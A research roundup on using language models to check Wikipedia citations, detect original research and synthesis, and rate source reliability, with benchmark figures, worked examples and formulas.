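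About 10 percent of the returned pages were unreadable because they were behind a paywall, showed only an abstract, or held the text in an element the program could not process. The researcher put the total loss at almost half of all citations. The counts above suggest about 40 percent, because each loss applies only to the citations left after the previous step.

Books and subscription journals include some of the best sources an article can have, but they are hard for a program to read. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a panel at which the art historian Oliver Wunsch said that chatbots tend to favor free online sources over authoritative books and paywalled scholarship. A chatbot's citations may therefore be easier to check than an expert's. A checker needs a separate "could not check" verdict, because treating unreadable sources as failed ones would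 push writers toward free web pages, even though the policy accepts print-only books just as readily.

Web pages mix their main text with menus, legal notices and code. The foundation's prototype removes these with a software library called trafilatura, while the volunteer tool does only light cleaning and cuts the text off after 12,000 characters. On 59 pages that both could read, the volunteer tool's version was typically about 30 percent longer, except where the cutoff applied. Extra text does little harm if the model is large, but a cutoff can remove the only passage that supports the claim. Thorough cleaning can also remove the publication date or the author's name, and some claims can't be verified without them.

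When a source is long, a program may first search it for relevant passages and give the model only those. Walden and colleagues found that standard search methods worked well when a single sentence in the source established the claim, but much less well when two or three sentences had to be combined. Those sentences were nearly nine sentences apart on average, so retrieving one slightly longer passage would not solve the problem. If the search misses half of the evidence, even a capable model will reject a sound claim.

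### Full, partial and missing support

The foundation's researcher then manually checked the sources for the first 51 claims. About 30 percent of the sources fully supported the claim, 25 percent supported part of it and 25 percent did not support it. Another 10 percent were not in English, but showed roughly the same mix when translated. The last 10 percent were behind paywalls or no longer loaded properly. All 51 claims came from people with fewer than ten edits, so these figures are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole.

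The result depends heavily on how partly supported claims are counted. About 38 percent of the claims the researcher could judge would pass if only full support counts, and about 69 percent would pass if partial support is enough. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back up medical claims with quotations, reports both a strict and a lenient rate for this reason. It also separates sources that don't cover a claim from sources that contradict it. This would help an editor, because a claim its source doesn't cover may only need a better source, while a contradicted claim is probably wrong.

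Partial support is common because sentences usually make several claims at once. One sentence in the sample says that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The researcher counted four components:

1. Soundgarden signed with A&M Records.
2. It did so in 1989.
3. A&M Records is a major label.
4. Soundgarden is a grunge band and was one of the first to sign to a major label.

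Suppose the cited article says that Soundgarden surprised its fans by signing with A&M in 1989. A program that looks for each component separately will find the first two but not the others, and could reasonably report that half of the sentence is missing from the source. The researcher suspects that many editors would accept the citation. They would want the source to mention the signing, the date and some sign that the signing was unusual, and would rely on other sources to show that A&M is a major label and that the band played grunge.

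Editors can do this without breaking their rule that a source must state the material explicitly, because the policy does not require a citation for a fact that nobody is likely to challenge, such as A&M being a major label. "One of the first" does need a citation, because people dispute claims of that kind. To apply the policy as editors do, a checker would have to know which components are likely to be challenged, but splitting the sentence gives them all equal weight.

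Splitting also multiplies the checker's own mistakes. If a checker recognizes support for a single component with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it will pass a fully supported sentence with *n* components with probability

*rⁿ*

If each component has a 95 percent chance of passing, a sentence with four components passes 81 percent of the time and one with ten passes 60 percent of the time. The first 50 claims in the foundation's sample had 4.5 components on average, and a few that listed awards or film roles had more than ten.

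*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that shows this strictness on real Wikipedia citations. The checker breaks a claim into parts, puts each part to more than one model and passes the claim only if the parts hold. On 358 claims from Wikipedia, it accepted 71 percent of the supported claims and caught 93 percent of the unsupported ones. One of its component models, reading each claim whole, accepted 88 percent of the supported claims and caught 83 percent of the unsupported ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the full system also combines several models' answers. The errors that Hobbs and Hinson sampled were mostly rejections of a fair paraphrase or of a claim with some trivial detail missing.

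On summaries of news articles, the same design caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while the single model, which read the whole text at once, caught 21. Many of the additional catches came from reading a summary one sentence at a time, which exposed a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. Splitting the text is therefore worth doing if the aim is to find errors, but a program still needs a sensible rule for combining the separate answers into a verdict.

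Counting the supported components is a poor rule, because a small addition can change a sentence's meaning. One claim in the foundation's sample was that future missions may coat the walls of spacecraft with paints made from radiation-resistant fungi. The source discussed such paints in connection with space travel but, as far as the researcher could see, contained nothing about future missions. The researcher marked the claim as unsupported because the prediction seemed to be the editor's own, and therefore original research. Alaexis instead labelled everything between clear support and clear failure "partial", including a sentence about immigration whose source did not support the phrase "the lowest three-year increase in decades". The same kind of sentence can therefore get different labels in two datasets that use the same three labels.

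Alaexis also recalled cases where an article stated as fact something its source had hedged or attributed to someone. Overstating certainty in this way is the same fault as the epistemological bias that editors correct in wording. Every name and number can still match, so a checker can find the error only by comparing how firmly the claim is stated in each text.

Careful writers also overstate their sources. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) required every quantitative claim in a set of published criteria to match a verbatim quotation from its source. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. One was contradicted by a source, and four were broader than the evidence. Fifteen claims are too few to establish a rate, but these errors occurred even though the writer had read the papers and was under no deadline.

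### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers use two measures to score the citations in a whole text. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, applied both to early AI search engines:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

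Suppose a passage makes five statements that need a source. Two have one supporting citation each. The third has three citations, only one of which supports it. The fourth has a single citation to an irrelevant page, and the fifth has none. Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 60 percent. Three of the six citations support their statement, so citation precision is 50 percent.

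These measures describe the text and are separate from the precision and recall of the checker. A text needs both high citation precision and high citation recall. A text that cites a source only for its one easily sourced claim can have perfect citation precision, and a text with ten links after every sentence may have high citation recall but force the reader to search for the link that supports the claim. In the 2023 study, human judges found that about 90 percent of the citations from Microsoft's Bing Chat supported their statements, but only 59 percent of its statements were fully supported.

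On Wikipedia, someone must first decide which statements need support. A person or program must also decide what counts as support, and the scores depend heavily on that decision. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that summarizes Reddit discussions. MiniCheck, a small specialized model, found no support for 28.8 percent of the claims, while an LLM judge found none for 11.0 percent. Both rejected the same 8.7 percent, and at least one rejected 31.1 percent. Claims about finance had the highest failure rate with both checkers. A single checker may therefore be useful for comparing texts even if its figure for any one text is unreliable.

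### How accurately models judge support

*Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni et al., 2022) describes SIDE, an early system Meta built to check Wikipedia's citations. Meta gave the example of an article about the Blackfeet boxer Joe Hipp, in which one claim cited a web page that, according to Meta, mentioned neither Hipp nor boxing. SIDE uses neural networks trained on existing citations to identify the ones least likely to support their claims and to search the web for better sources. For the worst-scoring 10 percent of citations, crowdworkers preferred SIDE's suggestion to the original source in 70 percent of cases.

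Wikipedia's users were less enthusiastic in a test that Scientific American reported when the work appeared in a journal in 2023. In that test, 21 percent preferred SIDE's source, 10 percent preferred the existing one, and 39 percent had no preference. A source that users prefer may still not support the claim, so these results don't show how often SIDE's suggestions would have met the policy.

More recent systems judge support directly. MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) is tiny by the standards of current language models, with 770 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. The researchers had GPT-4 write realistic examples of claims with subtle factual errors, then trained the small model on them to check each fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. It matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost, which matters because a long article can require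 hundreds of checks. MiniCheck's developers warn in *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* that checking an answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it.

They also assembled the main benchmark for this task, LLM-AggreFact. It now has 11 datasets, each made up of documents, claims and human yes-or-no labels for support. Scores are in balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught)

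A program that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent, however often that answer was correct. The table gives average scores over the 11 datasets and, where available, scores on WiCE, the dataset of 358 Wikipedia claims with their cited sources. The scores for GPT-4, the larger MiniCheck model and ThinknCheck come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), the score for Qwen3-32B comes from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last two come from Hobbs and Hinson.

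| System | Released | Average (percent) | Wikipedia claims (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 75.3 | not reported |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 2024 | 77.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| ThinknCheck, 1 billion parameters | 2026 | 78.1 | not reported |
| Nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 79.5 | 87.1 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 79.5 | 81.9 |

The two scores of 79.5 were the best averages as of mid-November 2026, but they are only about four points above GPT-4's, and Hobbs and Hinson's margin of error is one point either way. They also tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model on a tenth of the benchmark, and it did about as well as their own system. The 87.1 percent on Wikipedia claims is more encouraging, but that dataset has only 111 supported claims, so a difference of a few points between systems may be due to chance.

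As with wording, the labels probably account for part of the limit on systems' scores. On one dataset of answers to experts' questions, all the leading systems score about 60 percent. People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. When Walden and colleagues had pairs of their own team judge 160 Wikipedia claims on a scale from contradiction to full support, agreement was only 0.54 by Krippendorff's alpha. The benchmark's yes-or-no labels also can't record partial support.

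Another test, in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), used planted errors. The researchers generated a report on 25 subjects, from calculus to beekeeping, and altered about 60 percent of its sourced claims. One altered claim said that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The textbook page it cited was relevant but contradicted the claim, because it defined the series as an infinite sum. Eight models judged 624 pairs of claim and source, 18 percent of which were sound.

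The models' F1 scores for recognizing sound citations ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the margins of error all overlapped. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, cost roughly 50 times as much per judgement as the cheapest model. As in the tests of wording, the models differed more in strictness, and two with similar F1 scores could differ considerably in how often they accepted a bad citation or rejected a good one. Some labels were hard even for people to settle. On the 115 support judgements where a panel of six models had not been unanimous, each model agreed with the human reviewer's final decision only 43 to 67 percent of the time.

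A newer model is much better at accepting good citations but still accepts many bad ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. The model accepted 97 percent of the claims that people could trace to the cited source, and 89 percent of its acceptances were correct. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 claims (36 percent) that people could not trace there. All 19 were attributed to the wrong source, the same problem as in the *Terraria* case. When a claim was accepted only if both Opus 5.5 and a simple matching program accepted it, 51 of 52 acceptances were correct, but only about half of the traceable claims were confirmed. The researchers recommend using the language model to sort the remaining claims for human review and letting people make the final decision.

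### Trying the checks on Wikipedia

Volunteers were building tools to check citations before the foundation began its tests. An early script by the editor Phlsph7 required the user to select a sentence and paste in the source. It then quoted passages that might support the sentence. *AI Source Verification* developed from that work. When an editor clicks on a citation, the tool fetches the page and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim fully, partly or not at all, with an explanation. If the source is offline or behind a paywall, the editor can paste in the text.

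Alaexis tested several models on a small benchmark of about 100 checks and reports that the tool catches about 70 percent of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15 percent of good ones. Most of its warnings are still false alarms, because most citations are good. Claude did best of the models tested. Alaexis wrote in a second Phabricator discussion, *Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, that open-source models were only a little worse, but the tool's own page describes the commercial models as significantly better than the free option.

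Alaexis also found a real problem in only 2 to 5 percent of the references checked. By contrast, Walden and colleagues report in the 2025 version of their paper that 26.5 percent of the claims they checked in the main text of biographies had no support in the cited sources they could read. In the 2026 version, the figure is about 30 percent.

Much of this gap probably arises because they counted different things. Walden and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge single facts, so one sentence could contribute several failures. They also checked only sources that are free to read online, so a fact taken from a book cited in the same sentence could still count as unsupported. Alaexis counted references and included only problems that seemed genuine on inspection. A very strict checker could flag a quarter of the facts in a decent biography and find little that an editor would want to change.

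The foundation's researcher tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on 37 hand-labelled claims, using the prompt from Alaexis's tool. The model recognized unsupported claims well but was too strict with supported ones, and five of its rejections differed from the researcher's labels. Two happened because the text it received had no publication date. In another two, it required evidence for minor details, such as the singer Sabrina Carpenter being American. The fifth was about whether a few examples in the source justified the word "many" in the article. Supplying the dates would fix the first two, but the others depend on how much evidence editors expect.

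The same researcher's first prototype used the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck, which did not seem effective, though the log includes no figures for it. A small model's benchmark score may not carry over to web pages with missing text and claims taken from real articles. By spring 2026, a second researcher had joined, and they were assembling models to compare, with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters.

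Model size matters because there are so many edits to check. In December 2025, 78,460 edits to English Wikipedia added a citation through its visual editor. Even if software could read only half of the sources, it would have about 40,000 edits a month to check, or nearly one a minute. Alaexis's tool had 14 active users. The foundation was still deciding whether to show the results to newcomers as they add a citation or to the experienced editors who review recent changes. Wiki Education, which asks participants to verify suspect text by hand, wrote in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (July 2026) that it was still looking for a way to automate the comparison of claims with sources.

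## Detecting original research

A passage can contain original research even when a sound citation supports every sentence, because the sentences together may imply a claim that no source makes. The repaired Port Ellery passage implies that the plant drove the seals away but never states it. The checks described so far would miss this implied claim because they compare only written claims with sources.

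### A definition of synthesis

Let *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ be the sources that a passage cites, and let *c* be a conclusion that the passage states or implies. The passage is synthesis if

- *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ together suggest *c*, and
- no reliable published source, cited or not, states *c* about the article's subject.

Text can suggest a conclusion without entailing it. A reader will connect the fall in seals to the plant, even though the fall does not prove anything about the plant. Wikipedia's no original research policy requires a source to state the conclusion. Apart from routine calculations, it bars a new conclusion even if it follows logically from the sources. The rule also covers a single source. An editor may not combine a remark in chapter 2 of a book with one in chapter 9 to draw a conclusion that the book's author did not.

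In the policy's United Nations example, the sources give the organization's aim of keeping the peace and the count of 160 wars. The word "but" implies *c*, that the organization has failed. The reversed version uses "and" and "only" to imply the opposite from the same two facts, so a program that checks each fact separately has to rate both versions the same.

Searching for words like "but" and "despite" would not reliably detect synthesis, because many acceptable sentences contain them and synthesis can occur without them. The policy's longer example concerns two authors, Smith and Jones, who dispute whether Jones committed plagiarism by copying references from someone else's book. An editor adds an accurate account of a Harvard writing manual, which requires writers to cite the source they consulted but does not define breaking that rule as plagiarism. The reader will conclude that Jones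 is innocent of plagiarism, although the manual has nothing to do with Jones. To keep the paragraph, the editor would need a reliable source that makes the same point about this dispute.

### Pooled sources or one source at a time

The sentence "The Port Ellery plant opened in 2019 and cost $90 million" also joins two sources, but it is acceptable. The newspaper gives the date and the council's accounts give the cost. A checker has to pass this sentence and flag the one about the United Nations.

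| How the checker works | Plant sentence (acceptable) | United Nations sentence (synthesis) |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole sentence with all its sources pooled | Passes | Passes |
| Compares the whole sentence with one source at a time | Flags | Flags |
| Splits the sentence into facts and looks for one source for each | Passes | Passes |

Pooling the sources misses the synthesis because together they support both halves of the sentence. Requiring a single source to support the whole sentence catches the synthesis, but also flags the plant sentence and many others like it. Splitting the sentence into separate facts avoids flagging the plant sentence, but misses the synthesis because it drops the word "but" and the resulting list of facts doesn't include the implied claim that the United Nations has failed.

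To get both sentences right, a program would have to write out what the passage implies, add that to the list and require a single source for it. Finding implications then becomes the difficult step, because a program that is too quick to find them will infer an unstated argument from any two neighbouring sentences.

Even requiring a single source doesn't prevent all synthesis. A model such as MiniCheck, which can combine evidence from several sentences of a document, could classify as supported a conclusion drawn by combining two distant chapters of one book.

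A simpler test is whether each source mentions the article's subject, since the policy requires sources to relate directly to the article's topic. A text search could find that the Harvard manual does not mention Smith or Jones and that the wildlife survey does not mention the plant. But it would also flag a source cited only to show that A&M Records, which signed Soundgarden, is a major label, and it would miss synthesis from sources that all discuss the subject. The test is therefore better suited to picking out passages for a person to read.

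### Where rewording ends

A checker has to distinguish rewording a source from drawing an inference from it, which people also find hard. It can't just search the source for the claim's wording, because editors are supposed to summarize sources in their own words.

The claim that future missions may use fungi-derived paints is a good example. The Wikimedia Foundation's researcher did not accept a source that discusses such paints in connection with space travel, though another checker reasonably could have, because "may" asserts very little. In the log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the researcher separated such cases from ordinary partial support, where the claim usually seemed likely to be true and only lacked a citation for some detail. When the editor seemed to have added a new idea, the researcher generally chose "no" even if the source supported part of the sentence.

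The researcher was less sure about the article that turned a source's few examples into "many", and called it borderline between original research and a reasonable rewording. Counting the examples would not settle this, because a source that names four towns with desalination plants may have picked them from hundreds or may have listed every one it could find. An editor who knows the subject can often tell which, but a program with only the source's text may not be able to.

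### What editors found in STORM's articles

Clear cases of synthesis occur when language models write from many sources. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes STORM, a system that researches and writes an article given only a topic.

STORM first reads the tables of contents of Wikipedia articles on similar topics. A language model uses them to propose up to five perspectives on the topic, and the system adds a sixth for basic facts. For each perspective, the model plays both a Wikipedia writer who asks questions and an expert who answers them from web searches, for up to five rounds. A filter based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources removes untrustworthy sites. The model then drafts an outline from what it learned in training, revises it using the conversations, and writes each section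 from the collected pages that best match its headings. STORM collected an average of about 100 sources per article.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with articles from a simpler system, which searched for the topic and then for each section title. Two editors judged each pair and rated both articles from 1 to 7 on five qualities. One of these was verifiability, and the standard for it included the ban on original research.

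Editors rated STORM's articles 4.00 for organization, against 3.25 for the simpler system's, and preferred them in 26 of 40 comparisons. STORM's extra research did not appear to make its articles more verifiable, as they scored 3.80 on verifiability and the simpler system's scored 3.85. A score of 4 meant that sources supported the claims, with a few exceptions. Agreement between editors on verifiability was only 0.39 by Krippendorff's alpha, so the individual ratings are rough.

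The editors' comments help explain why. Eleven of them were complaints about unrelated facts or sources. One editor objected to a link between Typhoon Hinnamnor and climate change that the sources did not explicitly make, and another to a long digression about the band KISS in an article on an Australian football final. Shao and colleagues examined the comparisons that STORM lost and traced its low verifiability scores to such connections, which the editors could not verify.

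The same fault appeared when the researchers checked citations. A small language model judged that citations supported about 85 percent of STORM's sentences. One of the researchers then read the sentences from ten articles that the model had judged unsupported. The most common real error was improper inference, ahead of inaccurate paraphrases and irrelevant sources. For example, the article on Lahaina, a town in Hawaii, stated that religion had always been the most important part of Hawaiian life there. Its source discussed religion in Hawaiian life but did not mention Lahaina. A support checker has a chance of catching this error because the article stated the inference as a claim, but it would have had nothing to check if the article had only implied it.

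Another 12 comments concerned emotional or non-neutral language, such as 17 uses of "significant" in the Lahaina article. Shao and colleagues attributed this mainly to the sources, since much of the web is promotional and the model copied its tone. The article on the film *Gehraiyaan* said that a festival screening had highlighted "the power of stories in reshaping narratives about communities". The editor conceded that the source technically said this, but objected to repeating it in Wikipedia's own voice. A support checker would have correctly passed this sentence even though it broke the neutrality policy.

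STORM wrote its articles with GPT-4, so its error rates are a poor guide to newer research agents.

### Conclusions broader than the study

A model can also go beyond its evidence with only one document to summarize. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries that ten models had written of research from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of change:

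- a result about the people in a study becomes a statement about a whole category of people
- a result in the past tense moves into the present tense
- a description of a result becomes a recommendation

In one case, researchers reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to the leg "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

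The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one of these broad conclusions. Of the original abstracts, 20 did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

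Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee wondered whether mentioning inaccuracy had made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better, with the odds of a broad conclusion 76 percent lower at zero than at 0.7.

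Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full medical articles that specialists had already summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. But these specialists were writing for other experts, and a university press office might have been less careful.

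These figures probably overstate how often the summaries would break Wikipedia's policy. The count includes a summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, which few editors would call original research. Turning "safe" into "safe and effective" is far more serious, because it adds a medical claim. Peters and Chin-Yee treated any departure from the original's scope as an error, without judging whether each broader conclusion was justified. That makes sense for a summary but is stricter than the policy, which lets editors reword a source if they keep its meaning.

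Later studies suggest possible causes of the problem. *Generics in science communication* reports that models rated broad scientific statements higher than laypeople and experts did. If models find such statements more credible than people do, that could explain the overuse. Reliance on abstracts may be another cause. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. That study covered one model and one publisher. If the pattern is general, paywalls will lead both writing models and checkers to overstate results, because they can often read only the abstract.

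### Looking for the unsourced conclusion

To catch overgeneralization in a summary, a checker has to compare how strongly the summary and its source state the same claim. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) breaks this comparison into questions for an LLM judge, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or presents a hypothesis as an established fact.

Synthesis combines two or more sources, and an article with 100 sources has 4,950 possible pairs. Starting from the conclusions in the text is more practical than checking every combination. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) takes this approach to study "smoothing", in which a model combines evidence into a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

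Their program, SmoothScore, extracts the main conclusions of a report. For each conclusion, a "support agent" searches all the documents the report cites for evidence that supports it, and a "skeptic agent" searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence from both agents by topic. An LLM judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (a fundamentally misleading claim).

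One pattern researchers have found, "unsupported composition", is very close to synthesis. For example, a report claimed that three techniques for saving computation would together keep a very large AI model from becoming slow. The sources showed that each could help in some settings, but none included a test of all three together.

Singha Roy and colleagues ran SmoothScore on reports from seven systems, including several from 2026. They count a conclusion as materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more. On the largest set of questions, the share of materially smoothed conclusions ranged from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research. These figures cover every kind of smoothing, including overgeneralization from a single result. The judge is also fairly strict. In a check, a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to 62 percent of the conclusions that the judge had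 scored that high. But people also found the task hard, and two annotators agreed on the score only 58 percent of the time.

SmoothScore would need changes before it could enforce Wikipedia's policy, because it tests whether the evidence warrants a conclusion, whereas the policy requires a source that states the conclusion. One claim that earned the best possible score recommended protecting the useful parts of a neural network when it learns new tasks, and cited three documents for ways to do so. That conclusion is fair in a research report, but on Wikipedia it would be synthesis unless a reliable source had made the same recommendation. SmoothScore also checks conclusions that a report states, so it could easily miss the one implied by "but" in the United Nations sentence.

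A version for Wikipedia could add implied conclusions to the list and check whether any single source states each one. It would have to search beyond the cited sources, and a failed search is weak evidence that no source exists. Suppose that a checker finds 100 suspicious conclusions, that 60 of them have appeared in a reliable source, and that its search finds a source for 70 percent of those 60. It would clear 42 conclusions and flag 58, but 18 of the 58 (31 percent) would have a source that the search missed. The actual success rate may be lower than 70 percent, because software could not read roughly 40 percent of the citations in the Wikimedia Foundation's sample.

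This error rate is acceptable for a checker that only flags passages, because Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on the editor who adds the material. A flag can prompt the editor to name the source that draws the conclusion, and the checker doesn't have to establish that no such source exists. If the checker deleted the passages automatically, nearly a third of its deletions in this example would remove conclusions that only needed a citation.

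## Judging sources and measuring due weight

A conclusion is not original research if a reliable source states it, so a checker that finds a source for a conclusion must also decide whether that source is reliable. To judge due weight, it must do this for every source on the subject and then decide how much space each view deserves. Models can usually spot notoriously unreliable websites but are less dependable at judging respectable and middling ones. The existing tests closest to due weight measure something else, and some can reward false balance.

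### The perennial sources list

Wikipedia has no register of approved publications. Editors judge a source by what an article uses it for. If the same source keeps causing disputes, they summarize the discussions on the perennial sources list (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources*). *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) counted the web domains in each of the list's five categories.

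| Rating | Meaning | Domains, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Has a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking | 184 |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the case | 137 |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it | 178 |
| Deprecated | Editors generally prohibit it | 125 |
| Blacklisted | On the spam blacklist, usually because of persistent abuse | 569 |

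The list covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, and 73 percent of the listed domains are in the three worst categories. A respected geology journal that nobody has disputed will probably be missing, so a program can't treat a source as suspect just because it is unlisted.

Even for a listed source, looking up the domain isn't always enough, because some ratings depend on the date or the subject. Editors consider the technology site CNET generally reliable before October 2020 and generally unreliable from November 2022, after it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They have no consensus on the two years in between. Since June 2024 they have rated the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but generally reliable on hate groups in the United States. Editors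 treat bias separately from reliability. In 2010, they decided that Fox News was politically biased but generally reliable, and they later lowered its rating only for science and politics.

Most language editions have no list of source ratings. According to *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023), 12 editions had one in May 2023, but editors were actively maintaining only six. The Persian list had just 14 web sources. Copying the English ratings would fill the gap but impose one community's decisions on all the others.

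A publisher's rating also doesn't show whether a particular work is sound, since a good journal can retract a paper. Bayer's *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, an earlier research roundup in The Signpost, summarizes a study of 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Nearly 72 percent were problematic, because an editor had added them before the retraction or because the article didn't mention it. These citations lasted a median of 3.7 years. A bot can match citations against a database of retractions and add a warning, but someone still has to rewrite whatever the article based on the paper.

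### How well models rate sources

A model's own ratings could in principle cover sources that editors have never discussed. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested such ratings on 7,523 news sites. In the 2025 version of the study, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only each site's domain name and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1. They compared the scores with a list that combined six sets of expert ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

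The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Asking several models and accepting their shared answer would be a weak safeguard, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Some errors were misidentifications, as when five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Larger models more often declined to rate an obscure site, which is better than guessing but leaves the site unrated.

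In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of each outlet's home page and asked whether the outlet was reliable or unreliable. They used 2,286 English-language outlets that had been rated by NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites. The models correctly identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick labeled about a third of those unreliable. The same two models also answered "unreliable" for about three-quarters of the outlets that a second rating organization had placed in the middle.

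This pattern suits a tool that warns editors about dubious links, but it is a poor basis for judging due weight, because rejecting a reliable source removes its views from the count. The models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that the models learned to associate right-leaning vocabulary with misinformation because the two often occur together in the training data.

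The models may be relying largely on reputation. Given only a web address, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it could read the home page. Ratings based mostly on what people used to write about an outlet will lag behind a decline like CNET's. But ordinary readers are not a better alternative. When Loru and colleagues had 50 volunteers assess Italian news sites by a fixed procedure, the volunteers were about as likely to approve an unreliable site as a reliable one.

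All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may contain more information about obscure publications. A more recent study, *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used an LLM judge to rate 3,996 web sources cited by language models and search tools on eight qualities. The judge's ratings closely match those of experts. However, one of the qualities is objectivity, which Wikipedia does not require of a source.

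D'Ignazi and colleagues judged sources by how Wikipedia's editors treat them rather than by what the sources publish. They trained a small statistical model on 52 measurements for each domain, such as how long citations to it survive in an article and who removes them. Sources tended to be reliable if their citations survived for a long time, and unreliable if registered editors made the final removal. In articles on climate change, the model identified 83 percent of the unreliable domains, and 83 percent of the domains it flagged as unreliable were rated that way on the English list. Because the model doesn't read text, it can run in every language, though its F1 score fell from about 0.80 in the largest editions to 0.65 in mid-sized ones.

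Those figures probably overstate how well the model performs. The researchers left out the "no consensus" domains, which are the hard cases. The edit histories also ran until early 2024, so editors may have removed some citations because the list already rated the domain as unreliable. In that case, the model was partly detecting the effects of the list.

### Why a benchmark might not help

Johnson and colleagues understandably doubted that anyone would build a benchmark for source reliability, even though all three content policies depend on it. Researchers already score models against expert ratings and Wikipedia's own list, but those scores measure how well a model reproduces past decisions. Editors most need help with sources whose ratings are in dispute, and a test can't include correct answers for those sources until the discussion is over.

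A model that predicted the outcome of a discussion correctly could still do harm if editors adopted its ratings without holding the discussion. The reasons for a decision, and the evidence of errors that editors find during the discussion, let others challenge the decision later. If the adopted ratings then went into the list, the next model would learn from the previous model's predictions. Johnson and colleagues see one possible use for language models here, which is summarizing discussions. This would save editors a lot of work, as the discussion about the Anti-Defamation League took two months and involved 120 editors.

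### Due weight as a distance

Even with a perfect list of reliable sources, a checker would still have to compare the attention they give each view with the attention the article gives it. Suppose the sources contain *n* viewpoints. Let *p*ᵢ be viewpoint *i*'s share of the coverage in reliable sources and *q*ᵢ its share of the coverage in the article, so that each set of shares adds up to 1. A simple measure of the mismatch is

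*d* = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + … + |*p*ₙ − *q*ₙ|)

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It is 0 if the article's proportions match those in the sources exactly and 1 if the two have no viewpoint in common. The formula includes a factor of one half because space gained by one view is lost by others and would otherwise be counted twice. The distance is the share of the article's coverage that an editor would have to reassign to make the proportions match.

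Take a dispute in which reliable sources divide 90 to 10, and an article that presents it as 50 to 50:

*d* = ½ × (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4

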